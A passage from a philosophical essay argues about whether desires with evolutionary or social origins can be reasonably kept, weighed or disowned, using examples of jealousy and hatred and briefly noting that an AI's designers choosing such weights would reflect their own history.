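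People who take this view must accept that a disowned drive keeps some influence. Fred's hatred of Steve would still carry some weight, even if his other desires usually outweighed it. Someone must also set the weights, or choose where on the boat to stand, and the preference that guides that choice will come from evolution, upbringing or both. If an AI's designers make the choice, the choice will reflect their history as well as the person's.

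Both of these replies depend on the first. A desire that survives knowledge of its origin still has an origin, and so does a desire that receives a weight. If a person could not reasonably keep any desire that evolution or other people gave her, she would have none left to test or weigh. So only the first reply escapes the symmetry, and anyone who adopts it has to defend second-order desires without claiming that they have purer sources. Martin can say that his jealousy makes Elena unhappy, that it rests on a suspicion he knows to be false, and that he would enjoy his evenings more without it. These reasons would hold even if he had first wished to be less jealous because he wanted his friends to admire him.
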